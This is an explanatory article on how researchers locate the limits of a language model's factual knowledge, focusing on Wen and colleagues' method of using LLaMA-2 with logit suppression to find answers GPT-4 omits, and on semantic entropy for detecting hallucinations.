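# Using many candidate answers to find the limits of a language model's knowledge

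## Knowledge boundaries and questions with many correct answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns many facts, but not all of them, from the very large body of text it is trained on. When asked about something it never learnt, it often produces a fluent wrong answer, called a hallucination. A model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it can reliably give or recognise from those it cannot. Developers who know where this boundary lies can better decide when the model should answer, look something up or decline.

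Most studies look for the boundary of a model's knowledge with questions that have one right answer. Fewer use questions with dozens or hundreds of right answers, such as a request for land animals unique to Australia. In these studies, researchers collect as many different answers as they can, sometimes with the help of a second model, check which are new and which are true, and infer where the first model's knowledge stops. That inference depends on how a model picks one answer from the many it could give, and on what the researchers count as knowing.

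### How a model picks an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature setting. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

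Suppose a model has to name one animal unique to Australia, each animal is a single token, and only three animals are in play. With invented logits, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Animal | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 4 | 87.9% | 70.5% | 54.7% |
| Quokka | 3 | 11.9% | 25.9% | 33.1% |
| Numbat | 1 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 12.2% |

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen share p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the koala and the quokka together cover 96%, so the numbat is excluded and will never appear, however many times the question is repeated. Its absence then comes from the sampling rule and not from a gap in what the model learnt. These settings are ordinary. In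 *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran one of their models with p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7, which would also exclude the numbat.

Raising the temperature to reach rare answers can make a model's output incoherent. When Wen and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4, the text became scrambled after a few words, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of words is, rose from around 10 to more than 1,000. High temperature makes every improbable token more likely, and most of those tokens are nonsense rather than rare correct answers.

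Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower whether or not they are true. Some researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", also split its probability. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because the most probable first token may lead to an answer that is less probable as a whole.

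### Open-weight and black-box models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its numerical parameters. Anyone who downloads it can read all these scores and change them before the software draws a token. A black-box model runs on its owner's servers. Outsiders send it text and get text back, and they see probabilities only if the owner returns them.

Access to log probabilities and sampling settings varies by company and model. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced a feature that returned the log probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return these figures, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs programmers to remove log probabilities,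 temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and programmers cannot switch reasoning off in two of the family's models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The interface ignores requests for log probabilities, caps temperature at 1 and returns one answer per request. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that a restriction on sampling settings carries over from the earlier Claude Opus 5.

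When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning text, which varies from run to run. Even a full set of token scores from one run would therefore not give the answer's overall probability.

An outsider can still estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This is slow for rare answers because most samples repeat the common ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three small open-weight models. On questions about who wrote a given work, the last 200 answers from one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, added only 0.003 to the total probability covered by the first 800. Nearly all of those 200 were repeats or had tiny probabilities. For this reason, Wen and colleagues used a second, open-weight model to look for answers that GPT-4 had left out.

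### Defining the boundary

Early studies required little for a model to count as knowing a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) describes a widely used test from 2019 in which a model only has to complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" correctly. Later experiments showed that a model may complete one wording correctly but get a paraphrase wrong. Fierro and colleagues also ask whether a model can know a fact without knowing related facts, for example that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami but not that he lives in Miami.

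The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) accounts for wording in its definition of a knowledge boundary. It treats a fact as a set of question-and-answer pairs that express it, though a researcher can test only some of them. A wording succeeds if the model gives the right answer a probability above a threshold ε. The survey draws three nested boundaries. The outward boundary contains the facts for which every tested wording succeeds. The wider parametric boundary contains the facts held in the model's parameters, for which at least one possible wording would succeed. The universal boundary contains everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer.

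| Type of knowledge | Condition | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | P(a \| q) > ε for every wording tested | Inside the outward boundary |
| Prompt-sensitive known | P(a \| q) > ε for some possible wording, but below ε for some tested one | Between the outward and parametric boundaries |
| Model-specific unknown | P(a \| q) < ε for every possible wording, although humans know the fact | Between the parametric and universal boundaries |
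| Model-agnostic unknown | No question-and-answer pair exists, because no human knows the fact | Outside the universal boundary |

The two middle rows are hard to tell apart in practice. To show that a model lacks a fact, a researcher would have to try every possible wording of the prompt, which is impossible. Repeated failures are equally consistent with a model that never learnt the fact and one that learnt it but has not been given the right prompt. Li and colleagues observe that most existing methods aim at the outward boundary, the only one of the three that a test of a model's answers can trace directly.

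### Four senses of "knows"

Studies that report what a model "knows" can mean at least four different things by it.

The simplest definition of knowing is that the model gives the right answer when asked once. Benchmarks usually score models this way because it takes little compute, but Gekhman and colleagues argue that a single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether the model knows the fact, since a different phrasing or decoding method could have produced a different answer.

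A more generous test counts a fact as known if any of many sampled answers is right. Gekhman and colleagues asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Sampling can also overstate what a model knows, because a model that guesses will eventually give the right answer when there are few plausible ones.

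Recognizing a correct answer is a different skill from producing one. To test recognition, a researcher shows the model an answer and asks whether it is correct, or offers several options. One common measure, P(True), is the probability that the model's next token is "True" when it is asked to judge a proposed answer. Production and recognition can conflict. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4 listed raspberries among foods rich in vitamin A, but when asked which vitamins raspberries are rich in, it named others and said raspberries contain small amounts of vitamin A.

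Finally, a model may encode a fact in its parameters and in the activations it computes while processing a question. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such knowledge by training a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. They use the term "hidden knowledge" for what the model encodes but never expresses in its outputs.

"Encode" has more than one definition. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues measured encoding from the model's behaviour alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, cut off each source passage just before the fact, and had the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They count a model as encoding a fact if it succeeds more than half the time on at least one of these two tasks. It knows the fact only if it succeeds more than half the time on each of four questions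 asked without the passage. Two phrasings ask in the direction of the original text, and two ask in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The results depended heavily on the choice of definition. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they had to pick it from a list. For the same model and facts, a study that asks for answers would therefore find a much narrower knowledge boundary than one that offers a list of options. Part of that gap may come from guessing, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time.

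### Questions with many correct answers

Both of these experiments used questions with a single right answer, and Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact whose questions returned several. These are closed questions, which have a small, fixed set of correct answers, such as a date, a yes or no, or a multiple-choice option. Open-ended questions invite opinions or explanations and have no list of answers to check against. Semi-open-ended questions, the term used by Wen and colleagues, lie between the two. They have many correct answers, and a checker can judge each answer true or false.

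Wen and colleagues required each generated question to have several correct answers, rest on objective standards and keep the same answers over time. They also told the model writing the questions to avoid vague words such as "popular" or "important", but it did not always do so. One question asks for "famous lighthouses" on Atlantic islands, and it is harder to check whether a lighthouse is famous than where it stands.

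Asking a model to name land animals unique to Australia gives a clearer example. Wen and colleagues note that a model tends to give answers it is confident in first, like the red kangaroo, and less certain ones later, like the echidna. The echidna is a wrong answer because echidnas also live in New Guinea. A model might name the red kangaroo, the koala and the quokka, then the echidna, and never mention the numbat, which is a correct answer.

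Many studies would now have to label the question "answerable" or "unanswerable" for this model. This practice continues in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026), which describes a system that writes questions and sorts them into those a model can answer with confidence and those it cannot. No sorting rule works well for the Australian animals. If one correct animal is enough, almost every model passes, and the test doesn't measure knowledge of the rarer species. If the list has to be complete, almost every model fails, since Wen and colleagues estimate that a similar question has "maybe hundreds" of accurate answers. If the list only has to be free of errors, the result depends on when the model stops. It passes if it stops after three animals and fails if it adds a fourth, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Because the model knows some of the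 correct answers and not others, a researcher has to classify each animal separately.

The definition in the survey by Li and colleagues also needs care here. If a hundred correct animals were equally probable as the first item on the list, none could have a probability above 1%, so any higher threshold would mark them all as unknown, even to a model that knew every one. Asking about each animal in turn ("Is the numbat unique to Australia?") avoids this problem, but tests whether the model can recognize a correct answer rather than produce one. The survey mentions the mixed answers that models give to semi-open-ended questions under the heading of things unknown to humans, which is an odd classification because zoologists know where numbats live.

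Researchers disagree about how to interpret the lists of answers that models produce. Wen and colleagues hold that a second model can find what the first one lacks. Researchers who use semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, treat scattered answers as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. Others object that scattered answers may all be right, as they could be in the example of the Australian animals. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model encodes more knowledge than its answers show. If so, an answer missing from the list may still be encoded in the model.

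## The view that a second model can find what the first leaves out

Wen and colleagues argue that the answers most useful for finding a model's knowledge boundary are the ones it is least likely to give. Asking GPT-4 again mostly brings back its common answers, so they put the same question to a second model, steer it away from the answers GPT-4 has already listed, and check its answers. They count a true answer that GPT-4 left out, or any answer that GPT-4 misjudges, as beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary.

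A second model can only help in this way if the first leaves out correct answers. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of genes, includes questions with several right options, such as all the synonyms of a gene's name. Nearly every model left out right options more often than it chose wrong ones. *SciHorizon-GENE* attributes this to models picking the answers they are more confident in, although the test measured accuracy, not confidence.

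The second model also has to know things that the first does not. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. It sampled eight answers per question and counted a fact as known if at least 75% were right. For pairs of models from different families, both models knew only 16% to 61% of the facts that at least one knew.

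Low overlap makes it possible for a second model to help, but does not guarantee it. Suppose a small model knows a fifth as many facts as a large one, and the large one knows all of those facts too. The overlap is then only 20%, yet the small model adds nothing. Aijaz and colleagues found something close to this within Google's Gemma family, where the smaller of two models lacked 98% of the facts that the larger one lacked. A model from a different developer is more likely to help. Wen and colleagues paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters.

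### The questions and GPT-4's lists

To build their dataset, Wen and colleagues had a language model propose fields of knowledge and then write questions in each, as if for a professor testing students. Every question begins "Tell me a list of" and combines several conditions to make it harder. The dataset has 953 questions in 32 fields. One asks for deserts once covered by an ancient sea, and another for Victorian women writers whose work focuses on social reform. The sorting into fields is loose. For example, a question about films set around historical events appears under music.

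GPT-4 then answered each question in three rounds. For instance, it was asked for animals unique to Australia and then for more of them, with all its earlier answers still in the conversation. In about 7% of cases, GPT-4 replied at some point that it had already listed every answer it knew. It gave 52 answers per question on average.

Wen and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 gives its surest answers first, so they labelled the first 75% of each list "common-sense answers" and the last 25%, about 13 per question, "ambiguous answers". The label depends only on an answer's position in the list, not on whether the answer is true. It also could not be based on the answer's probability, because GPT-4's probabilities were not available.

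Other researchers don't need a second model because they start from a complete list of right answers. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) compares a model's list with a reference list, then calculates precision, the share of the model's items that are on the reference list, and recall, the share of the reference list that the model's list includes. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) sorts responses into complete, partial and failed recall. A response is complete if it contains every reference answer and no wrong ones, and failed if it contains any wrong answer. Both methods can identify which answers are missing, but only for questions where someone can compile the full list beforehand. Wen and colleagues wanted questions that might have hundreds of answers, many of them obscure. They could not compile full lists for these, so they needed another way to find what GPT-4 had missed.

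### Why the second model has to be open

GPT-4 could in principle produce the answers it left out, but raising the temperature or sampling repeatedly is an inefficient way to get them. Wen and colleagues also showed GPT-4 its existing answers as examples and asked for more, but its new lists overlapped with the old ones more than LLaMA's did.

*Attention Overflow* (2024) reports similar repetition in a test where models saw a list of numbers or films and had to guess the one missing item. Once the lists grew past 256 items, all the models increasingly named items already on them. GPT-4's lists were much shorter, so this effect may not explain its repeats, but it suggests that showing a model ever longer lists of answers to avoid will not solve the problem.

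With an open-weight model, researchers can directly lower the scores of tokens that would start an answer already on the list, instead of relying on instructions. This makes LLaMA-2-13B useful even though it is much weaker than GPT-4, since it only has to produce some answers that GPT-4 did not.

### How the suppression works

Before LLaMA chooses a token, it has turned the text so far into a list of d numbers called the hidden state, x. Its final layer is a matrix E with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score per token:

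y₁ = Ex

Wen and colleagues call y₁ the probability of the next token, but its entries are logits. The method changes them in three steps.

1. **Mark the known answers.** Take the first token of every answer that GPT-4 gave, and call it an anchor token. Build a vector Δy with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If there are n different anchor tokens, each of them gets 1/n and every other token gets 0.
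2. **Find the matching hidden state.** Calculate δx = E⁺Δy, where E⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of E. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has numbers, so usually no hidden state produces exactly the scores in Δy. The pseudo-inverse gives the one that comes closest, measured by the sum of squared differences.
3. **Subtract.** Turn δx back into scores, δy = Eδx, and subtract a multiple of them from the original logits:

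y₂ = y₁ − λδy = y₁ − λEE⁺Δy

The number λ controls the strength of the suppression, and Wen and colleagues set it to 80. LLaMA then samples its next token from the new scores. A separate repetition penalty makes LLaMA less likely to repeat its own answers.

Subtracting λΔy directly would be simpler, but the method goes through the hidden state to catch near-duplicates, such as "Pea" and "peas". Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows in E, so any hidden state that gives one of them a high score gives the other a high score too. The hidden state that the pseudo-inverse computes for "Pea" therefore also gives "peas" a high score.

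Substituting Ex for y₁ gives another way to see the method:

y₂ = Ex − λEE⁺Δy = E(x − λE⁺Δy)

Changing the scores this way has the same effect as moving the hidden state away from the known answers and then running the final layer as usual. The move depends only on GPT-4's list, so it is the same at every token LLaMA writes.

A small invented example shows the difference that the detour makes. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden state has two numbers. The rows of E are (1, 0) for "pea", (1, 0) for "peas", (0, 1) for "kale" and (0, 0.5) for "okra". The hidden state is x = (3, 2), so the logits are 3, 3, 2 and 1. GPT-4 has already listed "pea", which makes Δy = (1, 0, 0, 0). The pseudo-inverse is

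E⁺ = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ = [0.5, 0.5, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0.8, 0.4]

where the semicolon separates its two rows. Multiplying it by Δy gives δx = (0.5, 0), and multiplying that by E gives δy = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The mark on "pea" is now split evenly between "pea" and "peas". With λ = 4, both lose 2 from their logits. The table compares this with subtracting 4 × Δy directly.

| Token | Original logit | Probability | Logit after full method | Probability | Logit after subtracting λΔy alone | Probability |
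|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pea | 3 | 39.9% | 1 | 17.5% | −1 | 1.2% |
| peas | 3 | 39.9% | 1 | 17.5% | 3 | 65.7% |
| kale | 2 | 14.7% | 2 | 47.5% | 2 | 24.2% |
| okra | 1 | 5.4% | 1 | 17.5% | 1 | 8.9% |

Direct subtraction nearly eliminates "pea", but "peas" takes over most of its probability, so LLaMA would usually give the same vegetable again. The full method lowers both, and kale becomes the most likely answer. It moves the hidden state x from (3, 2) to (1, 2).

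Kale is still about 2.7 times as likely as okra. The method removes the known answers and brings up those LLaMA would have produced next, rather than searching for its least likely ones. Wen and colleagues expect these answers to be unusual because GPT-4 has already produced nearly all the common ones in its three rounds. If GPT-4 skipped a common answer, LLaMA would be likely to produce that instead.

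The suppression is also gentler than λ = 80 suggests. The entries of Δy add up to one, so each token is suppressed less when the list is longer. With 40 different anchor tokens, the amount to subtract for each starts at 80/40 = 2. The pseudo-inverse then spreads this over other tokens. In the example, "pea" kept half of its mark. Averaged over a whole vocabulary, a token keeps a fraction of its mark equal to d divided by the number of tokens, which for LLaMA-2-13B is 5,120/32,000, or 16%. Known answers can therefore still appear. LLaMA's list of foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat includes carrots and spinach, the first two foods on GPT-4's list.

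### Four kinds of answer beyond the boundary

Wen and colleagues next collected two verdicts on each ambiguous answer in GPT-4's lists and each new answer from LLaMA. GPT-4 judged from memory whether the answer met the question's conditions, and a model with internet access did so after searching for evidence. Both models labelled each answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Wen and colleagues treated the search-based verdict as the truth and defined four categories.

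| Category | Source of the answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified answer | GPT-4 | The search-based verdict is incorrect or unverifiable |
| Inaccurate evaluation | GPT-4 | GPT-4's own verdict differs from the search-based one |
| Hidden correct answer | LLaMA, after GPT-4 left it out | The search-based verdict is correct |
| Unexpected wrong evaluation | LLaMA, after GPT-4 left it out | GPT-4's own verdict differs from the search-based one |

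They place all four beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary, which they define as the extent of what a model knows well, past which it may start to hallucinate. An unqualified answer is a sign that GPT-4 has begun to hallucinate. An inaccurate evaluation suggests that GPT-4 does not understand its own answer, even if that answer happens to be true. A hidden correct answer is one that GPT-4 failed to produce in three rounds. An unexpected wrong evaluation shows that GPT-4 cannot judge an answer correctly even when someone else supplies it.

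The categories overlap. If GPT-4 lists the echidna as unique to Australia and later confirms it, the echidna is both an unqualified answer and an inaccurate evaluation. If LLaMA adds the numbat and GPT-4 rejects it, the numbat is both a hidden correct answer and an unexpected wrong evaluation.

The four categories also change what "ambiguous" means. At first, every answer in the last quarter of GPT-4's list is ambiguous. Under the four categories, a late answer is no longer ambiguous if it is true and GPT-4 judges it to be true. This second definition is better because it depends on what GPT-4 gets wrong rather than on where an answer appears.

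Correct answers that a model leaves out are the weakest evidence of a gap in its knowledge, because the model can still recognise answers it didn't list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one test the models judged each word separately, and in another they listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both tests with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Across Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

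The models were given every word, so they could not have left words out because they hadn't learnt them. The same models scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as code, so they also understood the rule. Chen and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in producing the set. The problem largely disappeared when a model could reason first. For GPT-5.1, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Wen and colleagues used GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model, and asked it to think step by step when it judged answers but not when it listed them.

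Listing Australian animals is harder than picking words from a list, because the model also has to recall the animals. Some of GPT-4's omissions will be real gaps in its knowledge. But if GPT-4 leaves out the numbat and then correctly confirms that numbats live only in Australia, the omission shows only a limit on what it lists, since it can still recognise the answer. A wrong verdict on the numbat would be stronger evidence of such a gap, because GPT-4 would have failed both to produce the answer and to recognise it.

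### Whether later answers are less certain

Before any of these checks, Wen and colleagues use position to decide which of GPT-4's own answers to examine. The best evidence for this shortcut comes from *From Loops to Oops* by Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024). They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 well-known answers each and prompted models to complete a list of 25. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The open-weight model Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then made-up ones, and finally repeated itself. The other models showed the same pattern, which also held on list questions drawn from Wikipedia. For every combination of model and dataset, the probability of an ordering this strong arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

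Part of this pattern follows from the design. If a question has at most 15 right answers, a list of 25 must contain at least ten wrong or repeated ones. Many of Wen and colleagues' questions have far more right answers than GPT-4 gave, so those questions did not force it to give wrong or repeated ones. However, when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt in a further test, the models still added invented answers. They did not test GPT-4, and they excluded Llama 2 13B because the version they downloaded performed so badly that they suspected a faulty upload. Wen and colleagues print readable lists from Llama 2 13B, so they seem not to have had this problem.

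Research on longer texts gives mixed support. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of the claims in 100-word biographies were accurate, compared with 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words, so most of the claims added in the longer biographies must still have been true. By contrast, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of model outputs.

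Errors can be more common late in an output for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes errors that gather near the end of summaries of long documents, where the model has the document to work from and does not depend on facts from training. Output length may itself cause some late errors, in lists as well as in summaries.

Wen and colleagues print three of GPT-4's lists in full, which show how the rule works. For one of them, GPT-4 was asked to name world capitals where more than two languages are official. Answers 23 to 48 are in alphabetical order by country, from Albania to the United Arab Emirates, and the alphabet then starts again with Australia. For most of the list, the order reflects the alphabet and is little evidence of GPT-4's confidence. Montreal, which is not a capital, comes second and so counts as common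 sense. Wellington comes 62nd out of 67 and counts as ambiguous, although English, Māori and New Zealand Sign Language all have official standing there.

In the list of 78 foods rich in vitamin A but low in fat, seven of the last 20 answers repeat earlier ones. Cantaloupe appears 10th and again 62nd, so the rule places it in both groups. Repeats at the end fit the pattern that Ivgi and colleagues found and may well mean that GPT-4 was running out of foods, but they do not lower GPT-4's confidence in cantaloupe.

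The printed examples of ambiguous answers do not consistently follow the rule either. Wen and colleagues present raspberries as an ambiguous answer, but raspberries are 46th of the 78 foods, and the last quarter begins at the 59th. Raspberry appears again in 74th place, which could explain the choice. Wen and colleagues also present two lighthouses as ambiguous, but these are 46th and 47th in a list of 97 and have no such explanation.

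A fixed cut-off is bound to cause errors, because it ignores how many answers a question has and how many of them GPT-4 knows. If GPT-4 knows 50 of the 52 answers it gives, it must know at least 11 of the 13 ambiguous ones. If it knows only 20, the first 39 must include at least 19 that it doesn't know. Wen and colleagues report no test of other cut-offs.

This weakness affects the four categories less than it affects any general claim about GPT-4's lists. The categories depend on the verdicts, so checking a familiar answer near the end does not make it an error. But errors near the top, like Montreal, fall outside the quarter the method singles out. The share of errors among the late answers also cannot be taken as the share in the whole list.

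### What suppressing a first token affects

The method also takes a shortcut on LLaMA's side by representing each of GPT-4's answers by its first token. Wen and colleagues reason that a model cannot produce an answer without producing its first token, and they assume that this token carries the main information about the answer. That assumption is reasonable for "kale", but not for "red kangaroo". Suppressing "red" also makes LLaMA less likely to name the sort of answers the method is meant to find, such as the red-tailed phascogale and the red-necked pademelon, two lesser-known marsupials that live only in Australia.

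Names in GPT-4's lists often start with the same word. Twelve of its 97 lighthouses start with "Cape", and suppressing that token lowers the probability of every other lighthouse name that starts with it, including Cape Florida Light. None of the 18 lighthouses that LLaMA produced starts with "Cape", though a list that short could lack one by chance. Two of GPT-4's other answers start with "The", which doesn't identify any lighthouse. Among the capitals, Port Vila adds "Port" to the tokens to suppress, which makes Port Moresby less likely to appear. GPT-4 left out Port Moresby even though it is the capital of Papua New Guinea, which has at least three official languages.

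The method can also miss a repeated answer that starts with a different token. GPT-4 listed "Red Bell Peppers" and "Yellow Bel Peppers", so the anchor tokens came from the colours, and LLaMA's first answer was still "Bell peppers". After GPT-4 listed Moscow, LLaMA gave "Moskva". The pseudo-inverse is meant to catch near-duplicates, but it can do so only for tokens whose rows in E are similar. It cannot connect "Red" with "Bell", because they are linked through the vegetable's full name.

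Researchers can remove a repeat by comparing the two lists, as long as they recognize that Moskva and Moscow are the same city, but they cannot recover an answer that LLaMA would have given without the suppression. The method can therefore show that GPT-4 left out a particular true answer, but not that LLaMA has given every answer it could have added.

Suppressing whole answers would avoid much of this. A program could leave the probability of "red" unchanged and lower the probability of "kangaroo" only after "red", so LLaMA could still start with "red" and name the phascogale. The program would have to track which listed answers the text so far could still become, whereas Wen and colleagues' method applies one fixed shift throughout.

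## The view that scattered answers show ignorance

Wen and colleagues needed a second model and a web search to find where GPT-4's knowledge ends. More commonly, researchers ask a single model the same question several times, without a web search, and measure how much its answers disagree. They assume the model knows the answer if it names the same city every time, and that it is guessing if it names six different cities.

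This view is based on how models learn. If many training texts state a fact, training makes one answer much more probable than the rest, and sampling keeps returning it. If few or none do, several plausible answers end up with similar probabilities, so the sampled answer varies. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, a different variant of the protein. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the view more strongly, treating incompatible answers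 to one question as a sign that the model has no stable belief about it.

The approach needs no list of right answers, so it can flag doubtful answers to questions that nobody has settled. In its simplest form it needs only the model's text, so it works on black-box models. It also needs no labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a classifier they had trained to predict errors from a model's activations, and the classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

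### How semantic entropy works

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Computing it over exact wordings would exaggerate a model's uncertainty, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.

1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 1.
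2. **Cluster.** Have a language model judge whether each answer entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Two answers belong to the same semantic cluster only if the entailment runs both ways. "Paris" entails "a city in France", but "a city in France" does not entail "Paris", so these two stay apart. An answer that matches no existing cluster starts a new one.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and apply the formula

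SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats. For black-box models, a discrete version replaces p(c) with the share of the samples that fall in the cluster.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times and says Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

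If all ten answers were Canberra, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. If all ten were different, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. The entropy does not depend on which answer is right. Seven Sydneys, two Canberras and one Melbourne would also score 0.80, and ten Sydneys would score 0.

Mistakes in clustering can make a model look uncertain when its answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The method groups answers only if they entail each other, and the year does not entail the full date, so it put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

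### How well it finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open-weight models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. For each question, they drew one extra answer at a very low temperature and marked it right or wrong. They scored each method of measuring uncertainty by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

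Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the trained classifier. The discrete version did about as well as the full one, so Farquhar and colleagues could use it on GPT-4 when the model's probabilities were unavailable.

Semantic entropy cannot catch every error, because a model that has learnt a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to confabulations. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many errors semantic entropy misses. They put 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, five times each, and computed the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability.

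| Five answers to a prompt | Cases | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Not all agree | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Disagreement among the five samples was a strong sign of error. A system that declined to answer whenever they differed would have raised its accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, while still answering 81% of the prompts. But in 40 of the 101 errors, all five samples gave the same wrong answer, so no measure of disagreement could have found them.

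The signal also varied with the task. AUROC was 0.656 for multiple-choice questions, 0.680 for mathematical problems and 0.963 for prompts that set a rule for the output, such as avoiding digits. For the last group, the program recorded only whether each response obeyed the rule, which was also the test of correctness, so the recorded answers were already marked pass or fail.

Semantic entropy does less well in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods for detecting hallucinations on 17 datasets, using the same responses for every method. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for five of the methods.

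| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT: do other samples contradict the answer? | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA: a classifier trained on hidden states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

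Semantic entropy ranks last of the five on every model. It faced harder conditions than in 2024, with five samples per question instead of ten. Several of the datasets also included answer options or a passage to read, whereas Farquhar and colleagues withheld such passages to provoke more confabulations. However, SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and scored higher on all four models. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how semantic entropy summarises disagreement, rather than from using disagreement as a signal.

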